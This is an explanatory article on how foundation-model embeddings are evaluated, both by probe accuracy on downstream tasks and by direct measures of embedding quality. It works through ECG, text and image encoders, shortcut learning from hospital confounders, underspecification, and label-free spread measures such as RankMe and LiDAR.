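# Testing the embeddings of foundation models directly, alongside their accuracy on downstream tasks

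## What is an embedding, and how are foundation models usually scored?

A foundation model is a large neural network that its developers train once on broad data (pretraining) and that other people then put to many uses. Many of these models work as encoders, which turn an input, such as a photograph, a sentence or a recording of a heartbeat, into a fixed-length list of numbers. That list is the input's embedding, or representation, and a search engine or a diagnostic program can use it without the original input.

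The quality of the embeddings matters to many people who will never train a model themselves. Researchers usually measure it indirectly, by putting a small classifier on top of each model's embeddings and ranking the models by how often the classifier is right. Representation-level tests, which measure the embeddings themselves, are newer. Whether they add anything depends on what the classifier's accuracy already measures.

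### From a heart recording to 512 numbers

*MS-ECG-FM* (Lewis, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes an encoder for electrocardiograms (ECGs), which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity taken with electrodes on the skin. A standard recording lasts ten seconds and has twelve channels, called leads, each measured 500 times a second, for a total of 60,000 voltages. The encoder cuts each lead into twenty half-second pieces and turns each of the 240 pieces into a list of 512 numbers. Twelve further layers mix information between the pieces, across time and across leads. The encoder then averages the 240 lists position by position, producing one list of 512 numbers for the whole recording.

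None of the 512 numbers is assigned to a particular measurement, such as the pulse. The information they carry depends on the pretraining, which in this case paired each recording with text from the same patient's file, such as an ECG report, a chest X-ray report or a discharge summary. Training adjusted the encoder until it could match a recording to its own text among the texts of other recordings. Nobody had to decide beforehand which diseases the embeddings would be used for.

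Researchers reuse embeddings mostly to save computation. Running the encoder takes the most computation, and it only has to happen once per input. *CanViT* (2026), a paper on computer vision, describes computing the embeddings, saving them to disk, and training the classifiers on them without loading the images again. *MMTEB* (Enevoldsen, Chung and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for text models, stored the embeddings of English sentences that recur across many language pairs in a translation test. This reduced the number of English texts to encode from 410,000 to 1,012.

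### Distance, direction and spread

A list of 512 numbers is a point in 512-dimensional space. The arithmetic is the same in two dimensions, which are easier to picture, so this example uses three embeddings of two numbers each: a = (3, 4), b = (6, 8) and c = (4, 3).

The ordinary (Euclidean) distance between two points is the square root of the summed squared differences. From a to b it is √(3² + 4²) = 5, and from a to c it is √(1² + 1²), about 1.4. Cosine similarity ignores how long the lists are and compares only their directions:

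cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the products, and |a| is the distance of a from the origin. The result is 1 if a and b point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. It is 50 / (5 × 10) = 1 for a and b, and 24 / 25 = 0.96 for a and c.

An item's nearest neighbours are the items closest to it, and which items those are depends on the measure. In the example, the nearest neighbour of a is c by distance but b by cosine similarity. Search systems tend to use cosine similarity. For example, in *DINOv3*, a report on Meta's image encoder of the same name, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) ranked the photographs in a database by their cosine similarity to a query photograph.

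The covariance matrix describes a whole cloud of points at once. It records how much each coordinate varies and how far the coordinates vary together. Take four embeddings centred on zero: (2, 2), (−2, −2), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The first coordinate has a variance of (4 + 4 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 2.5, and so does the second. The average product of the two coordinates, their covariance, is (4 + 4 − 1 − 1) / 4 = 1.5. The matrix is therefore

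[2.5  1.5]
[1.5  2.5]

Its eigenvalues are 4 and 1. Each eigenvalue is the variance along one direction, the first along the rising diagonal and the second along the falling diagonal, so 80% of the variance lies along the rising diagonal. If the second eigenvalue were 0, all four points would lie on a single line, and the second number in each embedding would add no information to the first. An embedding of 512 numbers has 512 eigenvalues, and most of them can be close to zero.

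### The standard procedure

To score a foundation model, researchers usually start by freezing the encoder, so its weights stay as they were after pretraining. They run a labelled dataset through it and set aside some of the resulting embeddings for testing. They then train a probe, a deliberately simple classifier, on the rest.

A linear probe multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight, adds up the results and checks whether the sum is above or below a threshold. In two dimensions, this divides the plane with a straight line. With weights 1 and −1 and a threshold of zero, the points (4, 3) and (3, 4) fall on opposite sides of the line. Because the probe is so simple, a good score suggests that the property it predicts was already present in the embeddings in an accessible form.

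For example, *LEAP-LLM* (2026), a paper on answering questions about ECGs, used a frozen encoder to turn each of 4,200 recordings, 600 from each of seven diagnostic classes, into 512 numbers. It trained logistic regression, a standard linear probe that outputs probabilities, on 3,360 of these embeddings and tested it on the other 840. The average score was 0.991, where 1 is perfect. The probe has 512 weights and an offset for each class, about 3,600 numbers in total, which makes it far smaller than the encoder.

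The k-NN probe requires no training. It finds the k labelled items whose embeddings are nearest to that of a new item and predicts their majority label. For example, if a new recording is at (2, 2), a healthy one is at (2, 3), and ill ones are at (4, 2) and (2, 5), the probe predicts "healthy" with k = 1 and "ill" with k = 3. Linear and k-NN probes can give different scores for the same embeddings. *A General-Purpose Self-Supervised Model for Computational Pathology* (2023) scored one encoder of tissue images both ways on a task with 32 cancer types. The linear probe reached a balanced accuracy (the accuracy within each class, averaged over the classes) of 0.685, and a k-NN probe with 20 neighbours reached 0.645.

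Accuracy, the share of correct answers, is misleading when one class is rare. If 5% of patients are ill, a classifier that labels everyone healthy is 95% accurate. Medical papers therefore often report F1, which combines precision (the share of patients labeled ill who are ill) with recall (the share of ill patients who are labeled ill) as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The other common metric is AUROC, the probability that a random ill patient gets a higher score than a random healthy one. Random guessing scores 0.5, or 50 on the percentage scale that many papers use.

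The last step is to average over tasks. *MTEB* (Muennighoff, Tazi and colleagues, 2022), the best-known text benchmark of this kind, ran 33 models on 58 datasets covering eight types of task. It scores classification by the accuracy of a logistic regression trained on the embeddings. For search, it uses no probe and ranks documents by the cosine similarity of their embeddings to the query's. A model's overall score is the mean of all its results, although accuracies, clustering scores and rank correlations have no common unit. No model was best on every task. ST5-XXL had the highest English average, 59.5, but scored 42.2 on search, where another model with a slightly lower average scored 50.3.

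MMTEB, the 2025 extension, has more than 500 tasks in over 250 languages. Enevoldsen and colleagues also report averages, but they order the models by Borda count, a voting rule that gives each model points for its rank on each task. This order can differ from the order by average. On the 132 tasks of the multilingual benchmark, multilingual-mpnet-base ranks above multilingual-e5-small even though its average is lower (52.0 against 55.5).

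An average AUROC should also be compared with an untrained encoder's score, because the 50 expected from guessing is often too low a baseline. Lewis and colleagues report a mean AUROC of 93.6 over 98 diagnostic labels for their ECG encoder, and 91.5 for its strongest rival. An encoder with the same architecture and random weights scored 83.6, which is 33.6 of the 43.6 points between guessing and the best model. This makes the two-point lead over the rival less impressive. Berger, Prakah-Asante and colleagues (2026), in the position paper *Evaluation of ECG Representations Must Be Fixed*, also found random encoders surprisingly strong. They suspect that the clinically relevant signal in an ECG is so plain that random processing doesn't destroy it.

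### Few-shot use and fine-tuning

A frozen encoder with a probe on top is only one way to use a foundation model. In few-shot use, the developer has a handful of labelled examples. In full fine-tuning, the developer keeps training the encoder's weights on the new task. This takes more compute and produces a separate encoder, with separate embeddings, for each task.

Lee, Lee and Chiang (2024), in *FEET*, proposed that every paper report all three scores. They objected that model makers choose how many examples to use, so scores from different papers can't be compared. The FEET protocol gives each model a frozen score, few-shot scores at 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 1,024 examples, and a fine-tuned score, along with the difference (delta) between the frozen score and each of the others. They tried it on classifying film reviews as positive or negative, and on predicting from a patient's history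 whether an antibiotic would work.

| Model and task | Frozen | 2 examples | 128 examples | 1,024 examples | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, film reviews (accuracy) | 47.5 | 52.8 | 78.5 | 82.0 | 86.0 |
| BioClinicalBERT, clindamycin (AUROC) | 75.0 | 53.9 | 56.9 | 59.6 | 67.6 |

Fine-tuning raised the score by 38.5 points in the first case and lowered it by 7.4 in the second. In the second case, the fine-tuned AUROC was below the frozen one for all eight antibiotics and all three medical models. Overfitting is a plausible explanation, since there were fewer than 6,000 patient records.

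The film-review row needs more caution. An accuracy of 47.5% on a yes-or-no question is worse than random guessing, and the F1 of about 32 is roughly what a classifier would get by giving every review the same label. These scores look more like the result of a poorly trained classifier than evidence about BERT's embeddings. The case for reporting all three modes still holds, but the size of the first delta is probably not reliable.

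Researchers still usually compare encoders with a linear probe, a single linear layer trained on the frozen encoder's output. Lewis and colleagues explain that this layer is easy to train the same way for every model, whereas fine-tuning each large model requires its own search for good settings, which nobody knows in advance. A few benchmarks use both linear probing and fine-tuning. *BenchECG and xECG* (2025), for example, scores ECG models with five training runs of each.

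### What users read into a good average

People who choose a model by its average benchmark score usually want it for a task outside the benchmark. They take the score as evidence that the model's embeddings are general-purpose, informative and unaffected by shifts in the data. Filice and colleagues (2026) state these three claims in *Looking Beyond Accuracy*, a benchmark of heart-signal models.

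"General-purpose" means that the embeddings will also work on tasks nobody tested. Siméoni and colleagues make this claim for DINOv3, and their tables show how it can fail for other encoders. On ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, a linear probe scores 89.1 on Google's SigLIP 2 and 88.4 on DINOv3. On finding other pictures of the same Oxford landmark, SigLIP 2 scores 25.1 and DINOv3 scores 60.7. Someone choosing a model for landmark search by ImageNet score alone would have picked SigLIP 2, which is much worse at that task.

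The second claim is that the embeddings carry the meaning that matters. Doctors recognise an enlarged left ventricle partly by adding the heights of certain waves in an ECG and comparing the sum with a fixed voltage. Many processing pipelines rescale each recording before it reaches the encoder, which removes the original voltage. The resulting embeddings may still do very well on rhythm disorders, which depend more on timing. Image embeddings have the same problem. In *Generative Embedding Benchmark*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to answer questions about a picture from its embedding alone. With seven different encoders, the answers scored between 28 and 33 out of 100, while a model given the picture itself scored 84.

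The third claim is that the embeddings still work under distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was built on and the data it is later used on. Siméoni and colleagues trained a probe on ImageNet photographs and tested it on sketches of the same kinds of object. DINOv3's score fell from 88.4 on the photographs to 71.3 on the sketches. Models with similar scores on the original kind of data can also differ more under shift. DINOv3 leads its predecessor DINOv2 by 1.1 points on ImageNet but by 12.6 on ObjectNet, a set of deliberately difficult photographs.

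A confounder is harder to spot than a change from photographs to sketches. A confounder is a property irrelevant to the task, such as the hospital or the scanner, that happens to correlate with the label. Suppose 90 of 100 ill patients in a dataset come from hospital B and 90 of 100 healthy ones from hospital A, and the two hospitals' machines leave slightly different traces in the recordings. If the embeddings carry those traces, a probe can learn the rule "machine B means ill". This rule is a shortcut, meaning that it predicts the label from the confounder. It is right 90% of the time, including on test patients drawn from the same two hospitals. At a third hospital, where every recording comes from one machine, the rule gives every patient the same answer.

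## What can a good accuracy score hide?

Whether a probe learns a shortcut such as "machine B means ill" depends partly on the training patients and partly on the embeddings. In a small example, we can work out how much each contributes.

### Two hospitals in two dimensions

Suppose two encoders each turn a recording into two numbers. The first number is +1 if the patient is ill and −1 if healthy. The second is +h if the recording comes from hospital B and −h if it comes from hospital A, so h measures how strongly the hospital's machine affects the embedding. For example, a recording of an ill patient at hospital B has the embedding (1, h). One encoder has h = 0.2 and the other has h = 5.

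If the training data are balanced, with ill and healthy patients at both hospitals, a linear probe with weights (1, 0) ignores the second number and classifies every patient correctly. The probe works for any h, so both encoders score 100%.

Now suppose that every ill training patient comes from hospital B and every healthy one from hospital A. The training embeddings are then only two points, (1, h) and (−1, −h), and many lines separate them. A common choice is the line with the widest margin, meaning the greatest distance to the nearest training point. For two points, that line is the perpendicular bisector of the segment joining them, which gives weights proportional to (1, h). On new patients with the same pairing of disease and hospital, both encoders again score 100%.

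An ill patient at hospital A has the embedding (1, −h). The probe's score for this patient is 1 × 1 + h × (−h) = 1 − h², and any score above zero counts as ill. With h = 0.2 the score is 0.96, so the probe correctly classifies the patient as ill. With h = 5 the score is −24, so the probe confidently classifies the same patient as healthy. It also gives a healthy patient at hospital B a score of +24. The scores change sign at h = 1, where the hospital shifts the embedding as far as the disease does.

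| | h = 0.2 | h = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, balanced training and test data | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy, disease and hospital coincide in both | 100% | 100% |
| Score of an ill patient at hospital A after the second training | 0.96 (ill) | −24 (healthy) |
| Share of the variance due to the hospital, balanced data | 4% | 96% |

In this example, the disease coordinate has no noise, so adding a single ill patient from hospital A to the training set would return the widest-margin weights to (1, 0). In real embeddings, ill and healthy patients overlap, so a few patients who break the link between hospital and disease may not outweigh a strong hospital signal.

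Rescaling every coordinate to the same variance is a common precaution, but it doesn't always solve the problem either. An encoder could represent the hospital in 25 separate coordinates, each +1 or −1, and the ill patient at hospital A would again score 1 − 25 = −24.

Some metrics would not reveal the failure even at a new hospital. Suppose a third hospital uses the same machine as hospital B. The h = 5 probe produces a score of 26 for ill patients there and 24 for healthy ones, so it classifies everyone as ill. The AUROC is still a perfect 1, because every ill patient has a higher score than every healthy one.

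### Present or dominant

The perfect score on balanced data shows that both encoders' embeddings contain the disease, but not how much of the embedding the disease makes up. *Task Priors* (Patel and Balestriero, 2025) proves this more generally for linear probes fitted by least squares. The lowest error such a probe can reach on its training data depends on which directions the embeddings vary in, but not on how much they vary along each one. Stretching the hospital coordinate from 0.2 to 5 therefore leaves that error the same. The proof assumes no limit on the probe's weights. Most probes used in practice are fitted with a penalty on large weights, which makes them somewhat sensitive to the amount of variance along each direction.

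Dominance matters most when there is no probe to correct for it. Suppose a doctor searches for recordings similar to one from an ill patient at hospital B. With h = 5, recordings from ill patients at hospital A are at a distance of 10 and those from healthy patients at hospital B are at a distance of 2, so the search returns the healthy patients first. With h = 0.2, the ill patients' recordings are at a distance of 0.4 and the healthy patients' are still at 2, so the search returns the ill patients first.

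Something similar happens with real text. In *Foundation Model's Embedded Representations May Detect Distribution Shift*, Vargas, Tsou and colleagues (2023) examined a collection of 1.6 million tweets labelled automatically by the emoticons they contained and 359 tweets on chosen subjects, labelled by people. When they plotted the embeddings along the two directions of greatest variance, five of six language models visibly separated the two sources. GPT-2 was one of the five, but although the source dominated its plot, a linear probe on its embeddings could still tell positive tweets from negative ones. Trained on 300 of the hand-labelled tweets, the probe was right on 86.3% of the other 59, compared with 57.8% for a GPT-2 with random weights. The researchers judged the separation by eye, and some of it may reflect subject matter, which also differs between the sources.

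A probe can also decode information that the model doesn't use. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which reviews the idea that models store features as directions in their embeddings, separates the claim that a model represents a feature from the claim that its later computation relies on that feature. Decoding the feature supports the first claim. To support the second, an experimenter has to alter the representation and see whether the output changes. For example, a probe might decode the hospital perfectly from an encoder's embeddings even though the diagnostic classifier doesn't use that information.

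### Many models with the same test score

When disease and hospital coincide, the weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, h) all classify every patient correctly. The first probe uses only the disease and the second uses only the hospital, but they get the same accuracy on any test set drawn from the same patients. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls this underspecification, meaning that a training procedure could return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Which one it returns depends on arbitrary choices, such as the random initial weights.

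One of their examples is a simple model of an epidemic. Early on, the number of infections grows at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is how long a person stays infectious. A β of 0.3 per day with a D of 10 days gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does a β of 0.7 with a D of 2 days. Both pairs fit the early case counts equally well. But in the standard equations, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair, and less than 5% with the second.

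To look for the same effect in image models, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in the random seed. Their accuracy on ImageNet averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the mean fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. On brightened photographs, however, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs did little to predict its accuracy on corrupted ones.

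They also trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, using images from four types of camera. On a fifth type, the copies' AUROCs varied more than on the standard test set. For two of the copies, the researchers compared predicted risks with actual rates of disease. The results for the two copies were almost identical on the four familiar camera types but clearly different on the fifth. The test set for the fifth type had only 287 images, but the extra variation was larger than such a small sample would explain (p = 0.007).

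Most of these models had been trained or fine-tuned for their task, so the experiments tested whole classifiers rather than frozen embeddings. The text experiment comes closer to testing embeddings. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained the language model BERT five times with different seeds and fine-tuned each version 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. All 100 models matched human ratings about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers then measured whether each model rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. The correlation between these preferences and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models. The pretraining seed accounted for part of the variation, so some of the difference was already in the encoder before fine-tuning.

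### Two networks that draw the same skull

Underspecified models behave differently on some input, but Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that two networks can give the same output for every possible input and still differ in a way that matters. Their "fractured entangled representation hypothesis" is that conventional training tends to produce badly organised representations. A representation is fractured if the network handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms, and entangled if concepts that should be independent interfere with each other. They contrast this with a unified factored representation, which stores each regularity once and keeps independent concepts from interfering.

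The evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. Each picture is the output of a small neural network that takes a pixel's position and returns its colour. One line of breeding produced a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues trained a network with the same architecture, starting from random weights, until it drew a practically identical skull. They used gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce error. Because the input is a position, they could also draw the activity of every internal neuron as a picture.

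In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and particular neurons correspond to the eyes, nose or mouth. In the trained network, the intermediate pictures are an irregular patchwork, and the symmetry appears only in the output. Kumar and colleagues then varied one weight at a time. Changing some weights in the bred network opened the mouth or closed one eye, whereas changing weights in the trained network only distorted the skull. The patchwork could have appeared only because the neurons were viewed one by one instead of in suitable combinations. To check this, they also varied the weights in random directions, and the difference between the networks remained.

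For large models, Kumar and colleagues have only suggestive evidence. GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but failed with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese, as if it had separate procedures for adding different things. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. They say that either the procedures merged or the additional training covered the gaps, and the answers alone don't show which. They also acknowledge that training on many skulls instead of one might produce symmetrical internals without any breeding.

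Later experiments tested whether the organisation has consequences. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), Lehman and Stanley built a network by hand to compute |x| as max(0, x) + max(0, −x), and trained others to produce the same curve. They then fine-tuned each network using only positive x, lowering the slope from 1 to 0.25 and raising it again 20 times. On negative x, the hand-built network stayed much closer to the original curve than the trained networks did.

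The advantage appeared only when the slope changed in small steps, and it disappeared when the new target was a saw-tooth wave, which doesn't fit the built-in symmetry. The bred picture networks also forgot less than trained ones on four tasks, including opening the skull's mouth. On a fifth task, which added an arbitrary X to one side of the skull, every network forgot a lot. Adding spare neurons to the bred networks made them forget more, which supports the view that their organisation had reduced forgetting.

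Gradient descent doesn't always produce a patchwork. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) measured the share of a network's weights that could be changed slightly without making the picture unrecognisable to a vision-language model. Networks trained by gradient descent scored higher if their depth suited the picture and if the researchers removed redundant neurons in a particular way. Networks pruned to the same number of weights by three standard methods scored zero. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) describes an intermediate case, in which AI models chose the pictures in a repeat of the Picbreeder experiment. The resulting skull network was less fractured than the trained one but had no separate controls for features such as the mouth.

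Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, encouraged regularity in a network's internal activity during training. They added a second network to reconstruct that activity from a compressed version, and penalised the first network when this was difficult. On division modulo 97, a small transformer trained this way reached 99% accuracy on held-out problems in about a twelfth of the usual number of steps. This difference is visible in ordinary held-out accuracy, though, since the standard transformer solved its training problems within 1,000 steps but stayed near zero accuracy on the held-out ones for tens of thousands more.

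Together, the experiments are good evidence that networks with equal accuracy can differ in how well they will learn something new. They are weaker evidence for testing embeddings, because most of the networks produce a single picture or curve, and the clearest diagnostic, varying the weights, tests the network rather than its embeddings. Nobody has yet shown that an embedding test can detect a fractured foundation model.

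### How much of a picture survives in its embedding?

An embedding can also lose information that no task on the benchmark requires. Li and colleagues try to measure that loss with their Generative Embedding Benchmark. A small adapter converts the embedding into a vector that takes the place of one word in the input of a language model with 0.6 billion parameters. For each encoder, they trained the adapter and the language model together on 738,000 conversations about pictures, with the same settings. They then asked 900 questions, split equally among everyday scenes, text in photographs, and documents such as charts and receipts. Answers based on embeddings scored far below answers based on the pictures themselves.

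The best scores in the three categories were 62.7, 23.7 and 15.2, so the embeddings preserved scenes much better than text. Guessing accounts for a good part of even these scores. When one model was given embeddings from the wrong pictures, its overall score fell from 32.9 to 21.1, so only about 12 points depended on having the right embedding.

Li and colleagues also gave the encoder the question with the picture, so that the embedding could mainly capture what the question required. They compared both sets of scores with scores on MMEB-V2, a standard benchmark that tests whether encoders rank the right item above other candidates.

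| Encoder | MMEB-V2 | Picture only | Picture and question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B | 77.8 | 33.2 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B | 73.3 | 32.9 | 44.9 |
| Embed-RL-2B | 66.8 | 29.2 | 45.9 |
| UME-R1-2B | 59.7 | 31.2 | 51.5 |
| VLM2Vec-V2 | 57.5 | 29.3 | 46.1 |

When the encoders receive only the picture, their ranking differs from the MMEB-V2 ranking, but the evidence for a real difference is weak. The top two are the same, the rank correlation is 0.7, and the 95% confidence intervals of all five scores overlap. When the encoders also receive the question, the rank correlation falls to 0.1. UME-R1-2B then beats Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B by 6.6 points, with intervals that don't overlap, although it is 13.6 points behind on MMEB-V2. This reversal looks real, but Li and colleagues trained only one language model per encoder and setting, so a second training run could give different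 scores.

The scores also depend on the language model that takes the embedding as input. In an earlier version of the test, training all of the model's weights gave 57.0, while LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, gave 38.0 with the same embeddings. Adding training conversations also kept raising scores, up to the full set. The benchmark therefore gives a lower bound on what an embedding contains. Like a linear probe, it measures whether information is present, not whether it dominates the embedding.

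### The case for simply adding tasks

The Generative Embedding Benchmark is itself a set of tasks with an accuracy score, which suggests a defence of accuracy. People use embeddings to do tasks, so a defect that never affected any task wouldn't matter. If a ranking leaves something out, researchers can add a task that depends on it. For example, landmark search exposed a weakness of SigLIP 2 that ImageNet classification had missed, and finding it required no theory of embeddings.

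Adding tasks works when somebody can name the missing ability and collect labelled examples. More of the same kind of task helps less. *A Large-scale Study of Representation Learning with the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark* (2019) searched all 15,504 ways of choosing five of its 20 image tasks, and many of these subsets ranked the models almost exactly as the full set did, provided the five tasks were diverse. This suggests the ranking is stable, but it also means the other 15 tasks added little to it. The study also warns that developers who test repeatedly on a few tasks risk tuning their models to those tasks.

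No finite list of tasks can establish that an encoder is good at tasks in general. A thousand photographs have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible yes-or-no labellings, most of them meaningless, so a claim about tasks in general must specify which labellings are likely. Patel and Balestriero do this by taking a reference model and assuming that two items are more likely to share a label the more similar their embeddings are in that model. The probability that they share a label is 1 / (1 + e^(−K/T)), where K is the similarity and T is a constant that controls how strict the rule is. With T = 0.5, a pair with similarity 1 shares a label 88% of the time, and a pair with similarity −1 only 12%. They can then calculate another model's expected score over all such tasks without training any probes.

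For 33 vision models, the scores calculated this way correlated imperfectly with the accuracy of actual probes on sampled tasks. However, the calculation ranked EfficientNet models highest, ahead of newer designs, and the reference model was also an EfficientNet. The method may just reward similarity to the reference model, in which case the scores depend on the choice of that model instead of the choice of tasks.

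Shifted test sets address the two-hospital problem better than longer task lists do. D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests such as scoring each group of patients separately, testing on data from a new instrument, or altering an input in a way that shouldn't affect the answer. Researchers can also apply the last test to embeddings directly, by checking whether the alteration changes them. In the example, the h = 5 encoder's accuracy would fall from 100% to zero on a test set of ill patients from hospital A and healthy patients from hospital B. Researchers have measured shortcut failures of this kind on tissue images from real hospitals.

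A shifted test covers only the shift its designers thought to include. Among the 50 copies of ResNet-50, accuracy on one kind of corruption did little to predict accuracy on another, so good accuracy with a fifth camera may do little to predict accuracy with a sixth. A low score also doesn't show whether the encoder or the probe's training data caused it, which a hospital needs to know when choosing between a new encoder and more varied training patients. A test of current tasks doesn't measure how well a network will learn later ones unless the test includes the later training, as Lehman and Stanley's did.

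Measuring the embeddings directly has a practical advantage over the shifted test, which requires confirmed diagnoses for exactly the combinations of hospital and disease that the training data lack. Estimating h requires recordings from comparable patients at both hospitals and the name of the hospital where each was made, which is usually already on file. But a large h is only a warning, because a probe trained on balanced data still classifies every patient correctly at h = 5.

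## Do embeddings that spread over more directions work better?

Some tests measure only how widely embeddings spread, so they need no labels such as diagnoses or hospital names. If nearly all the variance of a 512-number embedding lies along ten directions, most of the output is redundant. If embeddings that use more directions were better in general, anyone could compare encoders without labelled data. Comparing encoders this way works in some narrow cases and fails in many others.

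### How embeddings collapse

The interest in spread comes from self-supervised learning, a way of training image encoders without labels. The developer makes two versions of each photograph, for example two random crops, and trains the encoder to give them similar embeddings. An encoder can do this perfectly by giving every photograph the same embedding, but the embeddings are then useless. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) calls this complete collapse. In dimensional collapse, the embeddings still differ but lie in a low-dimensional subspace, like points in a room that are all on one sheet of paper.

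Every method of this kind includes something to prevent collapse. SimCLR pushes the embeddings of different photographs apart. VICReg penalises coordinates that vary too little or duplicate each other, and DINO trains the encoder to match a slowly changing copy of itself.

*RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) argues for treating spread as a sign of quality, using a 1965 theorem by Thomas Cover about how many labellings a linear classifier can reproduce. Four points have 16 possible yes-or-no labellings. A linear classifier can produce 8 of them if the points are on a line, 14 if they are in a plane with no three in line, and all 16 if they are in three dimensions and not all in one plane. A linear probe can't add missing directions, because it only computes weighted sums of the numbers it gets.

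Garrido and colleagues conclude that the highest training accuracy a linear probe can reach rises with the number of directions the embeddings spread over. For classification, it levels off once there are more directions than classes. A higher limit on training accuracy doesn't guarantee that the directions contain anything useful.

### Measuring the spread

The simplest measure of spread is the mean cosine similarity between random pairs of embeddings. It is close to 0 if the embeddings point in all directions equally (isotropic) and close to 1 if they all lie in a narrow cone (anisotropic).

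Mean cosine similarity can be a misleading measure of how evenly embeddings spread over directions. The embeddings (10, 1), (10, −1), (11, 0) and (9, 0) have a mean cosine similarity of 0.99, but their variance is the same in both directions. The similarity is high only because their average, (10, 0), is far from the origin compared with their spread. After subtracting this average from each embedding, the mean similarity falls to −0.33.

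The participation ratio avoids this problem by using the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which don't depend on where the cloud is:

participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

If k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is k. For the eigenvalues 4, 3, 2 and 1, the ratio is 100 / 30 = 3.33, so the variance is in effect spread over 3.33 of the four directions. For 9.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, which have the same sum, the ratio is 100 / 94.12 = 1.06.

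RankMe, the measure that Garrido and colleagues proposed, is a version of effective rank. It starts from the singular values of the table of embeddings, which are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues if the embeddings are centred on zero. Dividing each singular value by their sum gives shares p₁, p₂ and so on, and

RankMe = exp(−p₁ log p₁ − p₂ log p₂ − …)

This also equals k when k directions have equal variance and the rest have none. The square roots make weak directions count for more than they do in the participation ratio.

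In *α-ReQ*, Agrawal, Mondal and colleagues measured how quickly the eigenvalues shrink by sorting them from largest to smallest and fitting the curve λᵢ ∝ i^(−α). With α = 0 all eigenvalues are equal, and with α = 1 the second is half the first and the third is a third of the first. The researchers expected the best embeddings to have an α of about 1, according to *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen, 2026). On that view, embeddings can be spread too evenly as well as too unevenly.

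| Eigenvalues | Participation ratio | RankMe | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 3.33 | 3.88 | 0.92 |
| 9.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.06 | 2.23 | 3.35 |

Four eigenvalues are too few to fit α reliably, but the table shows that the measures can disagree. The top row is best by RankMe, and the middle row is best by α-ReQ.

In *LiDAR*, Thilak, Huang and colleagues (2023) pointed out a more basic weakness in all of these measures. Multiplying every embedding by a suitable matrix can change the eigenvalues almost at will without adding any information, and even a random network can have a high effective rank. They proposed counting only the directions that distinguish one input from another. Their measure, also called LiDAR, uses several altered copies of each input, made in the same way as during training. The covariance matrix B describes how the average embeddings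 of different inputs vary, and the covariance matrix W describes how the copies of each input vary around their own average. LiDAR is the effective rank of W^(−1/2) B W^(−1/2), calculated from its eigenvalues.

For example, suppose each of two coordinates has a total variance of 10. In the first, 9 comes from differences between inputs and 1 from differences between copies. In the second, 0.1 comes from inputs and 9.9 from copies, so it is almost entirely noise. RankMe and the participation ratio are both 2. LiDAR uses the ratios 9 / 1 = 9 and 0.1 / 9.9 = 0.01, which give an effective rank of 1.01.

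In 2020, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed another pair of measures for embeddings scaled to length 1. Alignment is the average squared distance between the embeddings of two versions of the same input. Uniformity is the logarithm of the average of exp(−2d²), where d is the distance between the embeddings of two random inputs. Lower values are better for both. Complete collapse gives an alignment of 0, which is perfect, and a uniformity of 0, which is the worst possible. If random pairs are at right angles, d² is 2 and uniformity is −4.

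None of these measures requires class labels, but they all need enough data. The embeddings of 100 recordings can have at most 99 nonzero eigenvalues, so a small sample makes any encoder look collapsed. Garrido and colleagues used 25,600 images for RankMe. LiDAR and alignment also need a way to alter inputs without changing what matters about them, which is easier for photographs than for ECGs. Thilak and colleagues needed 50 altered copies of each of 1,000 images for some encoders, and 10 altered copies of each of 10,000 images for encoders trained with VICReg.

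### Choosing between runs of one method

The early results were encouraging. Garrido and colleagues trained 110 encoders with five methods, varying settings such as the learning rate, and tested them with probes on ImageNet and ten other image datasets. Within each method, a higher RankMe usually meant higher accuracy. Choosing the setting with the highest RankMe, instead of using the labels to choose, lowered ImageNet accuracy by less than half a point on average. For example, when they chose a learning rate for VICReg, RankMe and the labels both led to an accuracy of 59.7%, while α-ReQ led to 36.2%. In one set of comparisons on the other datasets, α-ReQ did slightly better than RankMe on average, but its worst choices were worse than RankMe's.

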